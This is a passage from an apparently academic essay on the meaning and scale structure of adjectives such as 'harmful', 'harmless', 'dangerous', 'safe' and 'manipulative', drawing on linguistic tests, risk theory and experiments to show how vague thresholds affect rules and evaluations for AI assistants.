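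"The reply is not harmful, though it does a little damage" sounds acceptable. But the speaker may not regard the damage as harm, in which case the sentence is not evidence about the standard. Replacing "damage" with "harm" makes the test fairer but the result less clear. "The reply is not harmful, though it does a little harm" sounds strained, but less so than the sentence about wet hands. "The reply is harmless, though it does a little harm" is plainly contradictory.

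Kennedy could explain the strained sentence as imprecision, but that explanation works less well for "The reply is not harmless, but it is not harmful either", which sounds natural. To reject "harmless", the speaker has to take the small harm into account. If any harm above zero made the reply harmful, the speaker would then have to ignore the same harm to reject "harmful". It is simpler to suppose that the standard for "harmful" is above zero in this sentence. The equivalent sentence about a rod, "It is not straight, but it is not bent either", sounds contradictory.

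### Comparing two harmful things

If the floor is wetter than the countertop, the floor must be wet, but one rod can be longer than another without being long. This difference follows from Kennedy and McNally's definitions, because anything that exceeds another thing on a scale with a lowest degree must be above that degree. If "harmful" has a minimum standard, "A is more harmful than B, but neither is harmful" should be a contradiction.

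"Coffee is more harmful than tea, but neither is harmful" sounds fine, even to someone who accepts that both do a little harm. A sentence of the same form about two replies from a health-advice assistant sounds strained. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz (2017), in *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, found the same uncertainty with "despicable". A sentence saying that hiding a colleague's keys is more despicable than eating the colleague's snacks, but is not despicable, sounded odd to them, though they did not rule it out. They concluded that the comparison probably only suggests that hiding the keys is despicable, and that a speaker can withdraw the suggestion.

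Qing reports a similar reaction to "profitable". If one company loses 10 million dollars and another loses 100 million, the speakers he consulted mostly found calling the first "more profitable" technically true but very misleading. The sentence about the two replies could sound strained for the same reason, so the strain isn't enough to show that "harmful" has a minimum standard.

The scale of harm seems to stop at zero, unlike the scale of profit, which includes losses. If benefits counted as negative harm, a vitamin that improved people's health would be more harmless than a sugar pill that did nothing. That sounds wrong, because the sugar pill is already as harmless as anything can be.

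### Requests and "for a" phrases

"Pass me the tall one" implies that exactly one of the things in view is tall. The request works for two glasses of middling height because the standard for "tall" can move to a point between them. "Pass me the bent one" fails for two bent rods because both are above the standard for "bent". Researchers have also run this test on participants with other adjectives.

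Suppose one cleaning spray makes people's eyes water and another burns their skin. "Put the harmful one on the top shelf" seems to pick out the second spray. If both sprays burn skin, one slightly more deeply than the other, the request seems to fail, and the speaker has to say "the more harmful one". "The tall one" still picks out the taller of two very tall basketball players. So the standard for "harmful" seems to shift, but less freely than the standard for "tall". Imprecision could instead explain the first case, since the speaker may be ignoring the watering eyes.

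"The harmless one" also picks out a spray in the first pair, but only loosely, since a pedant could object that neither spray is harmless. Nobody could object to "the tall one" on the grounds that both glasses are shorter than most vases.

"For a" phrases shift the standard of "tall" but not that of an absolute adjective. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz point out that "straight for a TV antenna" suggests that the antenna is not really straight. "Harmless for a painkiller" likewise suggests that the painkiller does some harm. "Harmful for a painkiller" is understandable but slightly odd. "Unusually harmful for a painkiller" sounds better, but "unusually" itself introduces a comparison. The test also needs careful wording, because "harmful for a child" normally means harmful to the child.

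The table gives the judgement for each test and what it suggests.

| Test | "Harmful" | "Harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| "Completely" | odd; no highest degree | natural; end point at zero harm |
| "Slightly" | natural; standard of zero available | odd, like "slightly clean" |
| "Almost" | odd unless people know a limit; zero by default, but movable | natural; maximum standard |
| Adding "though it does a little harm" | strained after "not harmful"; unclear | contradictory after "harmless"; maximum standard |
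| "Not harmless, but not harmful either" | natural; standard above zero | natural; compatible with a maximum standard |
| "More harmful, but neither is harmful" | strained or natural, depending on the example; unclear | not applicable |
| "The … one", when both do harm | works if one is much worse; probably movable | works only loosely; maximum standard |
| "For a painkiller" | slightly odd; weak evidence for absolute | suggests it does some harm; absolute |

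"Harmless" behaves like a maximum-standard adjective. "Harmful" is harder to classify. Its scale starts at zero, and without further context any harm above zero seems to be enough for something to count as harmful. But speakers can also use a higher standard, most clearly when they say that something is neither harmless nor harmful. This is close to Rotstein and Winter's account of partial adjectives such as "dirty". It fits a strict minimum standard less well, because speakers would have to use "harmless" precisely and "harmful" loosely in the same sentence.

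Qing's account of "profitable" may also explain the mixture. He argues that the word has two readings, which the grammar produces in different ways. One has an exact standard of zero, as when a headline called the music service Spotify "finally profitable" when it reported its first profit. The other has a standard that depends on context. In Qing's example, an oil company that makes 5,000 dollars in a year is technically profitable but not profitable for an oil company. If "harmful" works like this, two people who disagree about reply C may be using different readings. On Rotstein and Winter's account, they are using the same meaning but putting its standard in different places.

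### Moral adjectives and more than one kind of harm

Other adjectives also give mixed results. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz say that moral adjectives do not fall neatly into either class. They tested words such as "ethical", "virtuous", "cruel" and "despicable", relying on their own judgements of constructed sentences. Most of their inference tests suggested that these adjectives are relative. For example, they found no contradiction in saying that eating animals is not cruel although it has some degree of cruelty. Two other tests suggested that the adjectives are absolute. "Perfectly ethical" and "slightly unethical" sounded natural to them, and "for a" phrases did not shift the standard, since "generous for a miser" sounded odd.

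They nevertheless conclude that moral adjectives are relative. They suggest that "for a" phrases have no effect because whether an act is despicable depends on the values of the person judging it, not on how it compares with other acts. A standard can therefore depend on context without depending on a comparison class, so "harmful" could be relative even though "harmful for a painkiller" sounds odd. The parallel between "harmful" and moral adjectives is limited, since a poisonous mushroom is harmful without being immoral, and people can count days of illness without consulting their values.

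They explain the use of "perfectly" and "slightly" by proposing that moral adjectives combine several dimensions, or respects in which a thing can have the property. "Perfectly ethical" then means ethical in every respect, and "slightly unethical" means unethical in some respect, so neither phrase has to refer to the end of a scale. "Harmful" also has several dimensions, such as illness and debt.

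Sassoon, in *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives*, warns that the standard tests give unclear results for such words, and proposes testing them by adding "except for". "Healthy except for high cholesterol" is natural because "healthy" tends to mean healthy in every respect, while "sick except for normal cholesterol" is odd because being sick in one respect is enough. The same pattern appeared in 1,300 naturally occurring uses of "except" with adjectives from eight pairs of opposites. "Harmless except for a little nausea" sounds natural and "harmful except for the stomach" sounds odd, so "harmless" seems to mean harmless in every respect and "harmful" to mean harmful in at least one.

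Being harmful in at least one respect is not the same as doing any harm at all, because each respect can have its own standard. Writing hᵢ(x) for the harm of x in respect i, and sᵢ for the standard in that respect, the condition is:

x is harmful if hᵢ(x) ≥ sᵢ for at least one i

Sassoon contrasts this with readings that first combine the dimensions, for instance as a weighted sum. The two methods can give different verdicts. Suppose the standards are 10 days of illness and 500 dollars of losses per 10,000 users, and a reply causes 8 days and 400 dollars. Both harms are below their standards. But if a day of illness counts as 50 dollars, the total is 8 × 50 + 400 = 800 dollars, which is above a combined standard of 500. On the any-harm reading, the two methods always agree, provided every weight is positive and no harm is negative, because the total is above zero exactly when at least one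 of the harms is.

"Completely harmless" seems to be evidence of an end point even if it only means harmless in every respect. If each respect allowed a little harm, a completely harmless reply could still be made less harmful. That sounded contradictory earlier, so "harmless" appears to require zero harm in each respect.

Faroldi and Soria Ruiz also prove that moral adjectives cannot always use a ratio scale, the kind that supports "twice as", because some moral values are not additive. If harms are not always additive either, a reply that causes fifteen times as many days of illness as another may not be fifteen times as harmful.

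### "Painful" and "powerful"

The suffix "-ful" doesn't determine how much of something an adjective requires, so "harmful" need not mean "full of harm". "Slightly painful" sounds natural, but "slightly powerful" sounds odd. "The injection is not painful, though it causes a little pain" is strained, while "the engine is not powerful, though it has a little power" is fine. "Painful" therefore behaves much like a minimum-standard adjective, and "powerful" like a relative one. "Harmful" sounds closer to "painful" in most of the tests.

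The ending "-less" is more regular. "Painless", "powerless" and "harmless" all combine with "completely" and describe the absence of something. There are exceptions, such as "priceless", which means extremely valuable.

"Powerful" and "powerless" also show that a word in "-less" does not determine the standard of its partner in "-ful". "Completely powerless" suggests that the scale of power has a lowest degree, yet an engine needs much more than that degree of power to be powerful. An end-point standard is only the default for closed scales, so "harmful" can be relative even if "harmless" is absolute.

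The verb "harm" somewhat supports the any-harm reading. Kennedy and McNally derive the scales of some adjectives from the verbs they come from. If the Mediterranean coast needs any rain at all, then rain is needed, so "needed" has a minimum standard. *Scales and Hedges in a Logic with Analogous Semantics* (2022) points out that "kill" refers to the lowest point on the scale of health but "harm" refers to no particular point, since an exceptionally healthy person can be harmed and still be healthier than average. Any worsening might then be enough for a person to count as harmed. But "harmed" describes the person who suffers and "harmful" describes the cause, so the two need not have the same standard.

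### One occasion and a general tendency

"This reply was harmful" can describe what happened on one occasion, while "smoking is harmful" describes a general tendency. If a reply made Ben ill, it sounds contradictory to say that on that occasion it harmed him but was not harmful. But "Peanuts are not harmful, though they harm some people" sounds fine. A statement about a tendency covers many occasions, so speakers have to decide how often harm must occur and how severe it must be. Kennedy and McNally note a similar range of meanings in "a much admired statesman", who may have many admirers or only a few who admire him intensely.

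This could explain why "coffee is more harmful than tea, but neither is harmful" sounded better than the same sentence about two replies. Coffee and tea bring to mind tendencies, and a small amount of harm may not be enough to call a tendency harmful. A reply is more likely to bring to mind a particular occasion, where any harm may be enough.

The division isn't strict. "The fall was not harmful; she only bruised her knee" describes one occasion, and it sounds acceptable even if a bruise is a small harm. It can also be unclear which kind of statement a speaker is making. Wellwood raises a related problem with Sassoon's earlier proposal that "slightly" uses different standards for stable and temporary properties. To test it, linguists would need a way to identify stable properties without relying on more tests of the same kind.

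Whether reply B breaks a rule can depend on which of the two kinds of statement the rule makes. Suppose Ben is the one user in 100,000 whom the reply makes ill. "The reply Ben received was harmful" and "replies like this are not harmful" can then both be true. If the rule "the assistant gives no harmful replies" applies to each occasion, and any harm counts, the assistant broke it when it answered Ben. The assistant did not break the rule if it applies to the general effect of giving that reply, with a standard of 10 days per 10,000 users.

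## "Dangerous" and "manipulative"

Linguists usually discuss "dangerous" together with its opposite, "safe". They broadly agree that "safe" describes a lack of danger but disagree about how much danger makes something dangerous. Kennedy lists "slightly dangerous" and "perfectly safe" as acceptable phrases, and Kennedy and McNally find that a treatment can be called "completely safe" but not "completely dangerous". "Bent" and "straight" follow the same pattern. On this theory, the scale of danger has a lowest degree but no highest one, and something is safe only if it is at the lowest degree. Any more danger than that makes it dangerous.

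Rotstein and Winter start from a similar intuition. "Dangerous" is close in meaning to "having some degree of danger", whereas "safe" does not mean "having some degree of safety". But they also describe a road with many bumps that is "almost dangerous". It is certainly not safe, though a careful driver could cope with it. Something that is almost dangerous is not dangerous, so this road is neither dangerous nor safe. The standard for "dangerous" must therefore be above zero.

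Kennedy could answer that the speaker is ignoring a small danger. But a speaker who calls the road "certainly not safe" is not ignoring the danger, just as a speaker who says "not harmless, but not harmful either" is not ignoring the harm. Another answer might be that "almost" measures bumps, so that a few more would start to make the road dangerous. But if the danger had not yet started, the road would still be safe, which the speaker denies.

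Kennedy's theory and Rotstein and Winter's are compatible on "safe" in most contexts, and on "dangerous" when nothing raises its standard. They conflict on the bumpy road, which is dangerous under Kennedy's conditions but not under Rotstein and Winter's. Frazier, Clifton and Stolterfoht are therefore wrong to regard the two theories as entirely compatible.

The disagreement affects what it means to say that something is not dangerous, as it did with "not harmful" and "harmless". A developer who promises that an assistant recommends nothing dangerous is promising that everything it recommends is safe, but only if any degree of danger makes something dangerous.

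"Safe" may not require the complete absence of danger. Rotstein and Winter revise their theory to allow for a door that is closed but not completely closed. In the revised version, "completely closed" means that the door is not open at all, while "closed" can also describe a door that is slightly open. If "safe" works the same way, a road with a little danger can still be safe, though not completely safe.

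Comparisons support the same conclusion. "Both routes are safe, but the inland one is safer" sounds as natural as the earlier sentence about two clean towels, and on Kennedy's theory the first half must again be loose speech. Siu challenges that defence for the towel sentence in *'Absolute' Adjectives in Belief Contexts*. If the challenge succeeds and extends to "safe", a specification that requires safe replies also needs a numerical threshold, and replacing "not dangerous" with "safe" will not provide one.

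### Safe except for some curves

A road can be dangerous in one place and safe in another. Rotstein and Winter compare two roads, one dangerous except for a safe stretch at its end and the other safe except for some very dangerous curves.

If a road is dangerous except for its last stretch, it follows that the road is not safe. But if it is safe except for some very dangerous curves, it does not seem to follow that the road is not dangerous. A driver could sensibly add "so it's a dangerous road", since a few bad curves may be enough to kill someone.

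Rotstein and Winter connect this with earlier work on parts and wholes. Rossdeutscher and Kamp argue that a man is healthy only if all his organs are, while one sick organ is enough to make him sick. Yoon finds a similar difference with plurals. The toys in a nursery count as dirty even if only some of them are dirty, but they count as clean only if all of them are clean.

Suppose three of an assistant's 1,000 replies are dangerous. By Yoon's pattern, the answer to "Are the replies dangerous?" is yes, and the answer to "Are the replies safe?" is no. "The assistant is safe except for three replies" may also be true, and it sounds much more reassuring. None of this depends on how dangerous a single reply has to be to count as dangerous. A specification has to state both that standard and how many replies may reach it.

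### From driving to driving fast

Gaio (2009), in *A Granular Account for Gradable Adjectives*, points out that "dangerous" and "safe" support inferences in opposite directions. If it is dangerous to drive in Paris, it is dangerous to drive fast there, but not vice versa. If it is safe to drive fast in Des Moines, it is safe to drive there, but again not vice versa.

The inferences work on either reading of "dangerous". Let d(x) be the danger of x, and suppose that driving fast is at least as dangerous as driving in general:

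d(driving fast) ≥ d(driving)

If d(driving) reaches the standard, then d(driving fast) reaches it too, wherever the standard is. The inference fails only if the standard changes between the premise and the conclusion, for instance because speakers start comparing fast driving in Paris with fast driving elsewhere. Since the inference sounds valid, speakers seem to keep the standard fixed, even if context set it.

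Gaio calls "dangerous" the positive adjective and "safe" the negative one. Kennedy and McNally list them the other way round, and Gaio's criterion favours their order. She associates negative adjectives with downward inferences, which go from a general case to a narrower one, and "dangerous" allows the inference from driving to driving fast. The standard is the same under either labelling, because zero danger is still at an end of the scale.

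A tester can use the inference about "safe" to avoid testing every group. If an assistant's advice is safe for the frailest patients, it should be safe for everyone else. This works only if danger rises steadily from the mild case to the extreme one, which is not always true. Driving very slowly on a motorway is dangerous, as is driving very fast, and a full course of antibiotics may be safe where half a course lets the infection return.

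### Probability and severity

Danger concerns harm that could happen, so a reply that has never made anyone ill can still be dangerous. To measure its danger, a tester needs to know the possible outcomes, how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. The tester can combine these in several ways. The table shows three invented remedies that an assistant might recommend.

| Remedy | Chance of illness | Days of illness if it happens | Average days per user |
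|---|---|---|---|
| F | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| G | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| H | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |

If the standard for "dangerous" is at least a 10% chance of illness, only F is dangerous. If it is an illness lasting at least 100 days, only G is. If it is an average of at least half a day of illness per user, F and G are both dangerous, and equally so. The harm figures for the health-advice replies were averages of this kind, so F and G would have had the same figure.

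If any danger at all makes a remedy dangerous, the choice between these measures doesn't matter, because all three remedies have some chance of causing some illness. With a contextual standard, a developer has to choose a measure before setting a threshold. Two people who agree that a standard of "low danger" is reasonable may still disagree about G if one is thinking of the odds and the other of the thousand days.

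"Dangerous" doesn't seem to measure only the probability of harm. If it did, "completely dangerous" should mean "certain to do harm", because probability has a maximum, 100%. But it doesn't mean that, and the phrase sounds odd. Severity has no obvious maximum, which would explain the oddness if the scale of danger includes severity. This is only weak evidence, since an adjective's scale need not match the quantity it seems to measure, as we saw with "expensive".

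A more practical difficulty for the any-danger reading is that almost everything, including staying in bed, has some chance of causing harm. If any probability above zero is enough, almost everything is dangerous and almost nothing is safe. Kennedy could again say that people who call things safe are speaking loosely, but they would have to be doing so nearly every time. Rotstein and Winter avoid this problem because they let the context determine what counts as zero danger. A chance of one in a billion can count as no danger, and any higher chance as dangerous.

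### Harm that could easily happen

Some philosophers think that danger is not primarily a matter of probability. Williamson (2009) argues in *Probability and Danger* that safety is "modal, not probabilistic, in structure", meaning that it concerns possibilities. Philosophers often describe these as possible worlds, or complete ways things could have gone. A person is safe from an event if it happens in no world close to the actual one. *Three conceptions of risk* quotes Pritchard's explanation that a world is close if little would have to change in the actual world for things to go that way.

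Two harms can be equally probable even when one is closer to happening, as an invented case shows. A pharmacy has a million identical bottles of a remedy, one of which is poisoned, and a customer picks one at random. In another pharmacy, a customer gets poison only if a supplier, a pharmacist and an alarm all fail, each with an independent chance of 1 in 100. The probability of poisoning is one in a million in both pharmacies. On the modal account, the first customer is in more danger, because they only had to reach for a different bottle to be poisoned, whereas three separate things had to go wrong in the second pharmacy.

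Williamson's main subject is knowledge. Someone can know many separate facts, each with a small risk of error, and it seems puzzling that the risk of an error somewhere among them can be large. He compares knowledge with safety, and gives safety two properties that a low probability lacks:

- Factiveness: if a person is safe from an event, the event does not happen. The actual world is as close to itself as any world can be, so an event that happens in it happens in a close world.
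- Closure: if a person is safe from each of several events, the person is safe from all of them together. If no close world contains one of the events, then no close world contains any of them.

Closure matters a lot for a rule that covers many replies. Suppose each of 1,000 replies has an independent 0.1% chance of harming someone, and the rule counts any chance below 1% as safe. Every reply passes, but the chance that at least one does harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With Williamson's notion, replies that are each safe are also safe together. But a tester then has to show that no close possibility contains harm, and a low rate of harm in a trial does not show this.

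Closure also faces the objection that small risks seem to add up, since a person who takes a thousand small risks appears to be in more danger than a person who takes one. *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* (2026) responds to a version of this objection that Hirvelä and Paterson raised in 2024 against the normic theory of risk, on which an outcome is riskier the less abnormal it would be. It argues that a reinterpretation of maximal risk can partly save the normic theory, and that Hirvelä and Paterson's own "unified" theory is very similar to the probabilistic theory and may share its shortcomings. The dispute is still open, so a specification can't refer to "the danger" of a reply as though everyone measured it the same way.

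The modal account offers a better zero point than probability does. It allows staying in bed to be completely safe even though the ceiling might fall in, provided a great deal would have to change for that to happen. But someone still has to decide how different a world can be from ours and count as close. "Close" is a relative adjective like "tall", so the account still depends on a contextual standard, now for "close" instead of "dangerous".

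### Hazard and risk

Toxicologists and regulators often replace "dangerous" with two more precise words, "hazard" and "risk". A hazard is something that can do harm at some dose, and a risk is the likelihood of harm at a particular dose, such as the one people receive. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which evaluates possible causes of cancer for the World Health Organization, makes this distinction in the preamble to its monographs. IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability of cancer given some level of exposure to the hazard.

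In the notation used for danger, let r(x, q) be the probability that x causes cancer in a person who receives the quantity q. The two notions then look like this:

- x is a hazard if r(x, q) > 0 for at least one quantity q.
- the risk from x is r(x, q) for the quantity q that a person actually receives.

"Hazard" in this sense has a minimum standard for both probability and quantity, because an agent qualifies if at least one quantity of it has a nonzero probability of causing harm. It therefore remains a hazard even if nobody receives enough of it to fall ill. Risk is a degree and has no standard of its own, so a regulator who wants to call a risk unacceptable still has to say how much risk is too much.

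IARC's monographs identify hazards only. Their title referred to the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" until 2019, when IARC changed it to the identification of carcinogenic "hazards". IARC lists hazards even when the risk appears low in some situations, because many people may be exposed at low levels and because the levels are unknown in many populations. Its working groups don't estimate what happens at exposures lower than those in the available data, and they don't recommend regulation. But they expect the identification of a hazard to lead to some protective action, either directly or after someone else has assessed the risk.

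IARC groups agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, though the groups are easily mistaken for degrees of danger. Group 1 contains agents that are carcinogenic to humans, Group 2A those that probably are and Group 2B those that possibly are. An agent known to cause a few cancers a year is therefore in a higher group than one that may cause thousands but that researchers have barely studied. Group 3 contains agents that are "not classifiable", for which the evidence in humans and in experimental animals is inadequate (BBEMG, *Hazard classification of IARC*), so being in Group 3 does not mean that an agent is "safe".

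The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that people often misunderstand the difference between hazard and risk, and accuses the agency of systematically overstating hazards, with harmful effects on regulation and lawsuits. The misunderstanding is a real problem, because a reader who learns that something "causes cancer" will probably take this as a statement about ordinary amounts of it. But it doesn't follow that the hazards are overstated, since an agent can be capable of causing cancer and still be unlikely to do so. Showing overstatement would require separate evidence that the working groups misjudged whether agents can cause cancer.

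Rules for AI systems can have the same ambiguity. Suppose an assistant explains how to mix two cleaning products, and the mixture gives off a toxic gas. If "dangerous" means hazardous, the reply is dangerous because somebody could use it to do harm. If it means risky, whether the reply is dangerous depends on who asks, how many of them try it and what they could have found elsewhere. A tester can often establish a hazard from the reply alone, but also needs information about the users to estimate the risk.

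### Manipulative messages and manipulative assistants

Linguists have written little about "manipulative", although developers use the word in rules for their systems and the European Union's AI Act restricts manipulative techniques. The usual tests can give a first idea of how the word works. The judgements below are about constructed sentences, and speakers may well disagree about some of them. The table separates acts, such as sending a message, from agents, such as an assistant that sends many messages.

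| Test | Message | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly manipulative" | natural | natural |
| "Completely manipulative" | natural only if it means "very" | natural only if it means "very" |
| "Almost manipulative" | natural | slightly odd |
| "Not manipulative, though it manipulates people a little" | contradictory | strained |
| "Not manipulative, though it has manipulated someone once" | contradictory | natural |
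| "More manipulative than the other one, but neither is manipulative" | strained | natural |

"Manipulative" resembles "harmful" in the first two tests. "Slightly manipulative" suggests a standard of zero, and "completely manipulative" gives no sign of a highest degree. But the test with "completely" was most informative for "harmless", and "manipulative" has no everyday opposite of that kind. "Honest" is not such an opposite, because a message can manipulate someone by telling the truth selectively. "Completely free of manipulation" sounds natural, which suggests that manipulation has a zero, but the phrase tests the noun rather than the adjective.

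"Almost manipulative" is natural for a message that pushes hard but stays just within what the speaker finds acceptable. "Almost harmful" sounded odd without a known limit, so the contrast could be evidence that the standard for "manipulative" is higher up the scale. But the speaker may instead be measuring pressure, and may think the message contains a lot of pressure but no manipulation. The same doubt arises with "The message is not manipulative, though it plays on your guilt a little," which sounds fine only because an appeal to guilt need not be manipulation.

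"Manipulative" describes a message by what it does and an agent by what it tends to do, much as "harmful" can describe either one occasion or a general tendency. A message that manipulated someone was manipulative, but an assistant that manipulated someone once in a million conversations may not be, just as a person who once told a lie is not necessarily a liar.

More surprisingly, "manipulative for a charity appeal" and "manipulative for a salesman" both sound natural, whereas "harmful for a painkiller" was slightly odd. People expect some emotional pressure from a charity appeal, and the phrase means that this one applies more than they expect. This makes "manipulative" look more like a relative adjective than "harmful" does, even when it describes a single act.

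A tendency can also exist before anyone has observed it. An assistant may be able to manipulate users but never do so because nobody has given it a reason to. In IARC's terms, the ability is a hazard and the likelihood of manipulation in ordinary use is a risk. A rule that an assistant "must not be manipulative" could forbid either one, or only the manipulative messages it sends.

### The standard inside the definition

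A definition could settle what counts as manipulative without any help from the tests. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed one that turns on whether an influence sufficiently engages people's capacity for reflection. The word "sufficiently" does the same job as *pos*, the silent element that brings in a standard. Let e(x) be the degree to which a message engages the reader's reflection, and let s be the degree that is sufficient. The definition then becomes:

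x is manipulative if e(x) < s

Suppose a user wants to cancel a subscription, and an assistant can send one of three messages. The first lists what the user will lose and save by cancelling. The second adds that most people who leave regret it. In the third, the assistant asks how the user can leave after everything they have been through together. The table gives invented scores for e, from 0 to 10, and shows how far each message falls short of two possible standards.

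| Message | e | Shortfall if s = 5 | Shortfall if s = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists gains and losses | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions regret | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Appeals to the relationship | 2 | 3 | 5 |

"Manipulative" is a minimum-standard adjective when measured by the shortfall. Any shortfall above zero makes a message manipulative, and a larger one makes it more manipulative. But the zero point of this scale depends on s, which the definition leaves open. A developer can therefore ban even the slightest manipulation without saying whether the assistant may mention regret. Similarly, in Rotstein and Winter's theory, context can move the lower bound even when any amount above it is enough for the adjective to apply.

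The standard also can't be the same for every situation. Shouting "Look out!" when a car is coming engages hardly any reflection, but nobody would call it manipulative. A sales pitch that engaged as little reflection would be manipulative. How much reflection is sufficient seems to depend on how much time people have and what the decision means for them.

A definition could also require that the influence be hidden and that the manipulator intend it. Hiding has degrees too. A price in small print is less hidden than one that appears only after payment, so the definition would again have to say how hidden is enough. Intention seems more like a yes-or-no matter, but it is hard to establish for an AI system. A tester could instead check whether the system chooses different words when influence would benefit it, but that test would also need a standard for how large the difference must be.

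### From ratings to a verdict

People who evaluate AI models for manipulation have to turn measurements into a verdict, so they can't leave the cut-off to context. An invented evaluation shows how much the verdict depends on the cut-off. Raters read 1,000 messages from each of two assistants, V and W, and score each message from 1 ("not at all manipulative") to 7 ("extremely manipulative"). The table gives the share of messages that count as manipulative under four cut-offs.

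| A message is manipulative if its score is at least | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 4% | 6% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 3.5% |

Assistant V manipulates twice as often as W if any manipulation counts, but less than half as often if a message has to score 5 to count. Every row uses the same scores. V often uses mild pressure, while W rarely uses any but uses stronger pressure when it does. An evaluation that reports only one of these percentages therefore can't show which assistant is more manipulative, even if every score is accurate.

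The lowest cut-off corresponds to the reading of "manipulative" on which any amount of manipulation is enough. It is also the hardest to apply reliably, because a score of 2 may mean that the message is slightly manipulative or that the rater was not quite sure. Asking raters for a yes or no doesn't remove the problem, because each rater then applies their own standard and the evaluators can no longer recalculate the results with a different one.

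Evaluators could avoid ratings by giving one group of people messages from the assistant and another group neutral information, then comparing the two groups' decisions. This measures influence rather than manipulation, since sound arguments also change people's minds and attempts at manipulation can fail. The comparison is more useful if the evaluators also find out how the messages worked, for example by telling people afterwards what the assistant left out and asking whether they would still decide the same way.

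Deciding whether an assistant as a whole is manipulative requires a second cut-off, for how many of its messages must be manipulative. Suppose a message is manipulative if it scores at least 4, so that V sends 40 manipulative messages in 1,000 and W sends 60. If one manipulative message is enough to make an assistant manipulative, both assistants are, but if at least 5% of its messages must be manipulative, only W is. With a cut-off of 3 for messages, V sends 100 and W sends 90, so both are manipulative under the same 5% cut-off.

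## Experiments on where the standard is put

Linguists base their claims about requests such as "the tall one" largely on how the requests sound to them. Syrett, Kennedy and Lidz (2009), in *Meaning and Context in Children’s Understanding of Gradable Adjectives*, tested such requests with real objects. Thirty children aged three to five saw two objects at a time, and a puppet who was learning to ask for things requested one of them, for example "the long one". The children could hand over an object or tell the puppet what was wrong with his request. Twenty-four university students did the same task with an experimenter instead of the puppet. Everyone first practised on a few requests, some of them faulty, so they knew they could refuse.

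A later experiment, also with 30 children and 24 adults, replaced "spotted" and "full" with "bumpy" and "straight". The table gives the percentage of participants who handed over the object with more of the property. The children's figures are averages over the three age groups.

| Request | Objects | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the long one" | two long rods | 90% | 100% |
| "the long one" | two short rods | 100% | 96% |
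| "the big one" | two small blocks | 93% | 96% |
| "the spotted one" | one spotted disk, one plain | 100% | 100% |
| "the spotted one" | two spotted disks | 20% | 4% |
| "the bumpy one" | two bumpy boards | 17% | 0% |
| "the full one" | one full jar, one not | 100% | 96% |
| "the full one" | two jars, neither full | 67% | 12% |
| "the straight one" | two wires, neither straight | 43% | 12% |

With "long" and "big", nearly everyone moved the standard to a point between the two objects, even when both were long or both were small. With "spotted" and "bumpy", hardly any adults did this, although one disk clearly had more spots than the other. A minimum standard predicts this result, because both disks count as spotted. The children did not hand over the disk with more spots, so they were not simply hearing "the spotted one" as "the more spotted one".

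The results for the jars are harder to interpret. Two thirds of the children handed over a jar that was not full. Eighteen of the 30 had taken part in an earlier study that asked which jars were full. None of those 18 had called this jar full, but 11 handed it over anyway. Order also mattered, since all 15 children who saw this pair before they saw a full jar handed one over, compared with five of the 15 who saw the full jar first.

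Syrett and colleagues attribute this to imprecision. They argue that the children knew neither jar was full but gave the puppet the one that came closest. Response times support this account. Across the first two experiments, children took about 1.2 seconds to touch the not-quite-full jar after last looking at it, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 seconds for a full jar or the bigger of two blocks. Accepting a loose use of "full" therefore seems to take extra time, while moving the standard for "big" does not. A few adults also handed over the wrong jar in the second experiment, but they said afterwards, unprompted, that they had made a mistake and knew what "full" meant.

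Each participant saw each of these pairs only once, and with ten children in an age group, one child changes the group's figure by ten percentage points. The adults were all students on a linguistics course. Both disks had spots that were easy to see. If one disk had had a single faint dot, adults might have ignored the dot and handed over the other disk. Syrett and colleagues suspect that adults would likewise have accepted a jar as "full" if it had been filled closer to the top.

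### Reading "slightly clean" and "slightly dirty"

The linguistic tests with "slightly" and "completely" also depend on judgements that a few linguists made about their own sentences. Frazier and colleagues ran four experiments with students at the University of Massachusetts to see whether other people share those judgements. In the first, 60 students decided as quickly as possible whether sentences such as "this table is slightly clean" were acceptable. No student saw the same sentence with both "clean" and "dirty", so their answers could not have come from directly contrasting the two.

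Students accepted 84% of sentences with maximum-standard adjectives such as "clean", but only 57% when "slightly" or "a little" was added. For minimum-standard adjectives such as "dirty", adding these words made little difference (85% and 83%). The two classes differ, but less sharply than the linguists' verdicts imply, since students still accepted most sentences like "slightly clean".

Rotstein and Winter treat "clean" and "dirty" as a pair that can leave a middle ground, and "complete" and "incomplete" as one that cannot. If the possibility of a middle ground affected "slightly", the two kinds of pair should have given different results. Acceptance dropped more for pairs without a middle ground, but the difference was not statistically significant.

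The second experiment tested contradictions. A sentence like "our cars are both completely safe, but my husband's is more dangerous than mine" should be contradictory, because if "completely safe" means zero danger, neither car can be more dangerous than the other. The 48 participants accepted 32% of such sentences, compared with 47% with the adjectives swapped ("completely dangerous, but safer"). The difference is in the expected direction, but people who accepted nearly a third of the supposed contradictions either read them carelessly or did not take "completely safe" to mean zero danger.

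In the third experiment, 36 people read whole passages while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. They spent about 2.7 seconds on the first line when it contained a phrase such as "slightly clean", and about 2.5 seconds when it contained "slightly dirty", "completely clean" or "completely dirty" instead. They slowed down before they reached the next line, so readers seem to notice the mismatch between "slightly" and "clean" during ordinary reading, without a question to prompt them.

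The fourth experiment tested sentences like "the plates were mostly clean", which can mean that most of the plates were clean or that the plates were clean to a large degree. The 48 participants chose the second meaning 57% of the time for words like "clean" and 40% of the time for words like "dirty". The sentences included "the neighborhoods were mostly safe". A developer who says that an assistant's replies are "mostly safe" should expect readers to disagree about whether this allows a few dangerous replies or a little danger in all of them.

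These experiments support the division between the two classes, but they don't show exactly where the standard for "dirty" is. "Slightly dirty" would sound fine whether any dirt counts or context can raise the standard above zero. The test words included "safe" and "dangerous", whose results are not given separately, but not "harmful".

### "Not dirty" is less than "clean"

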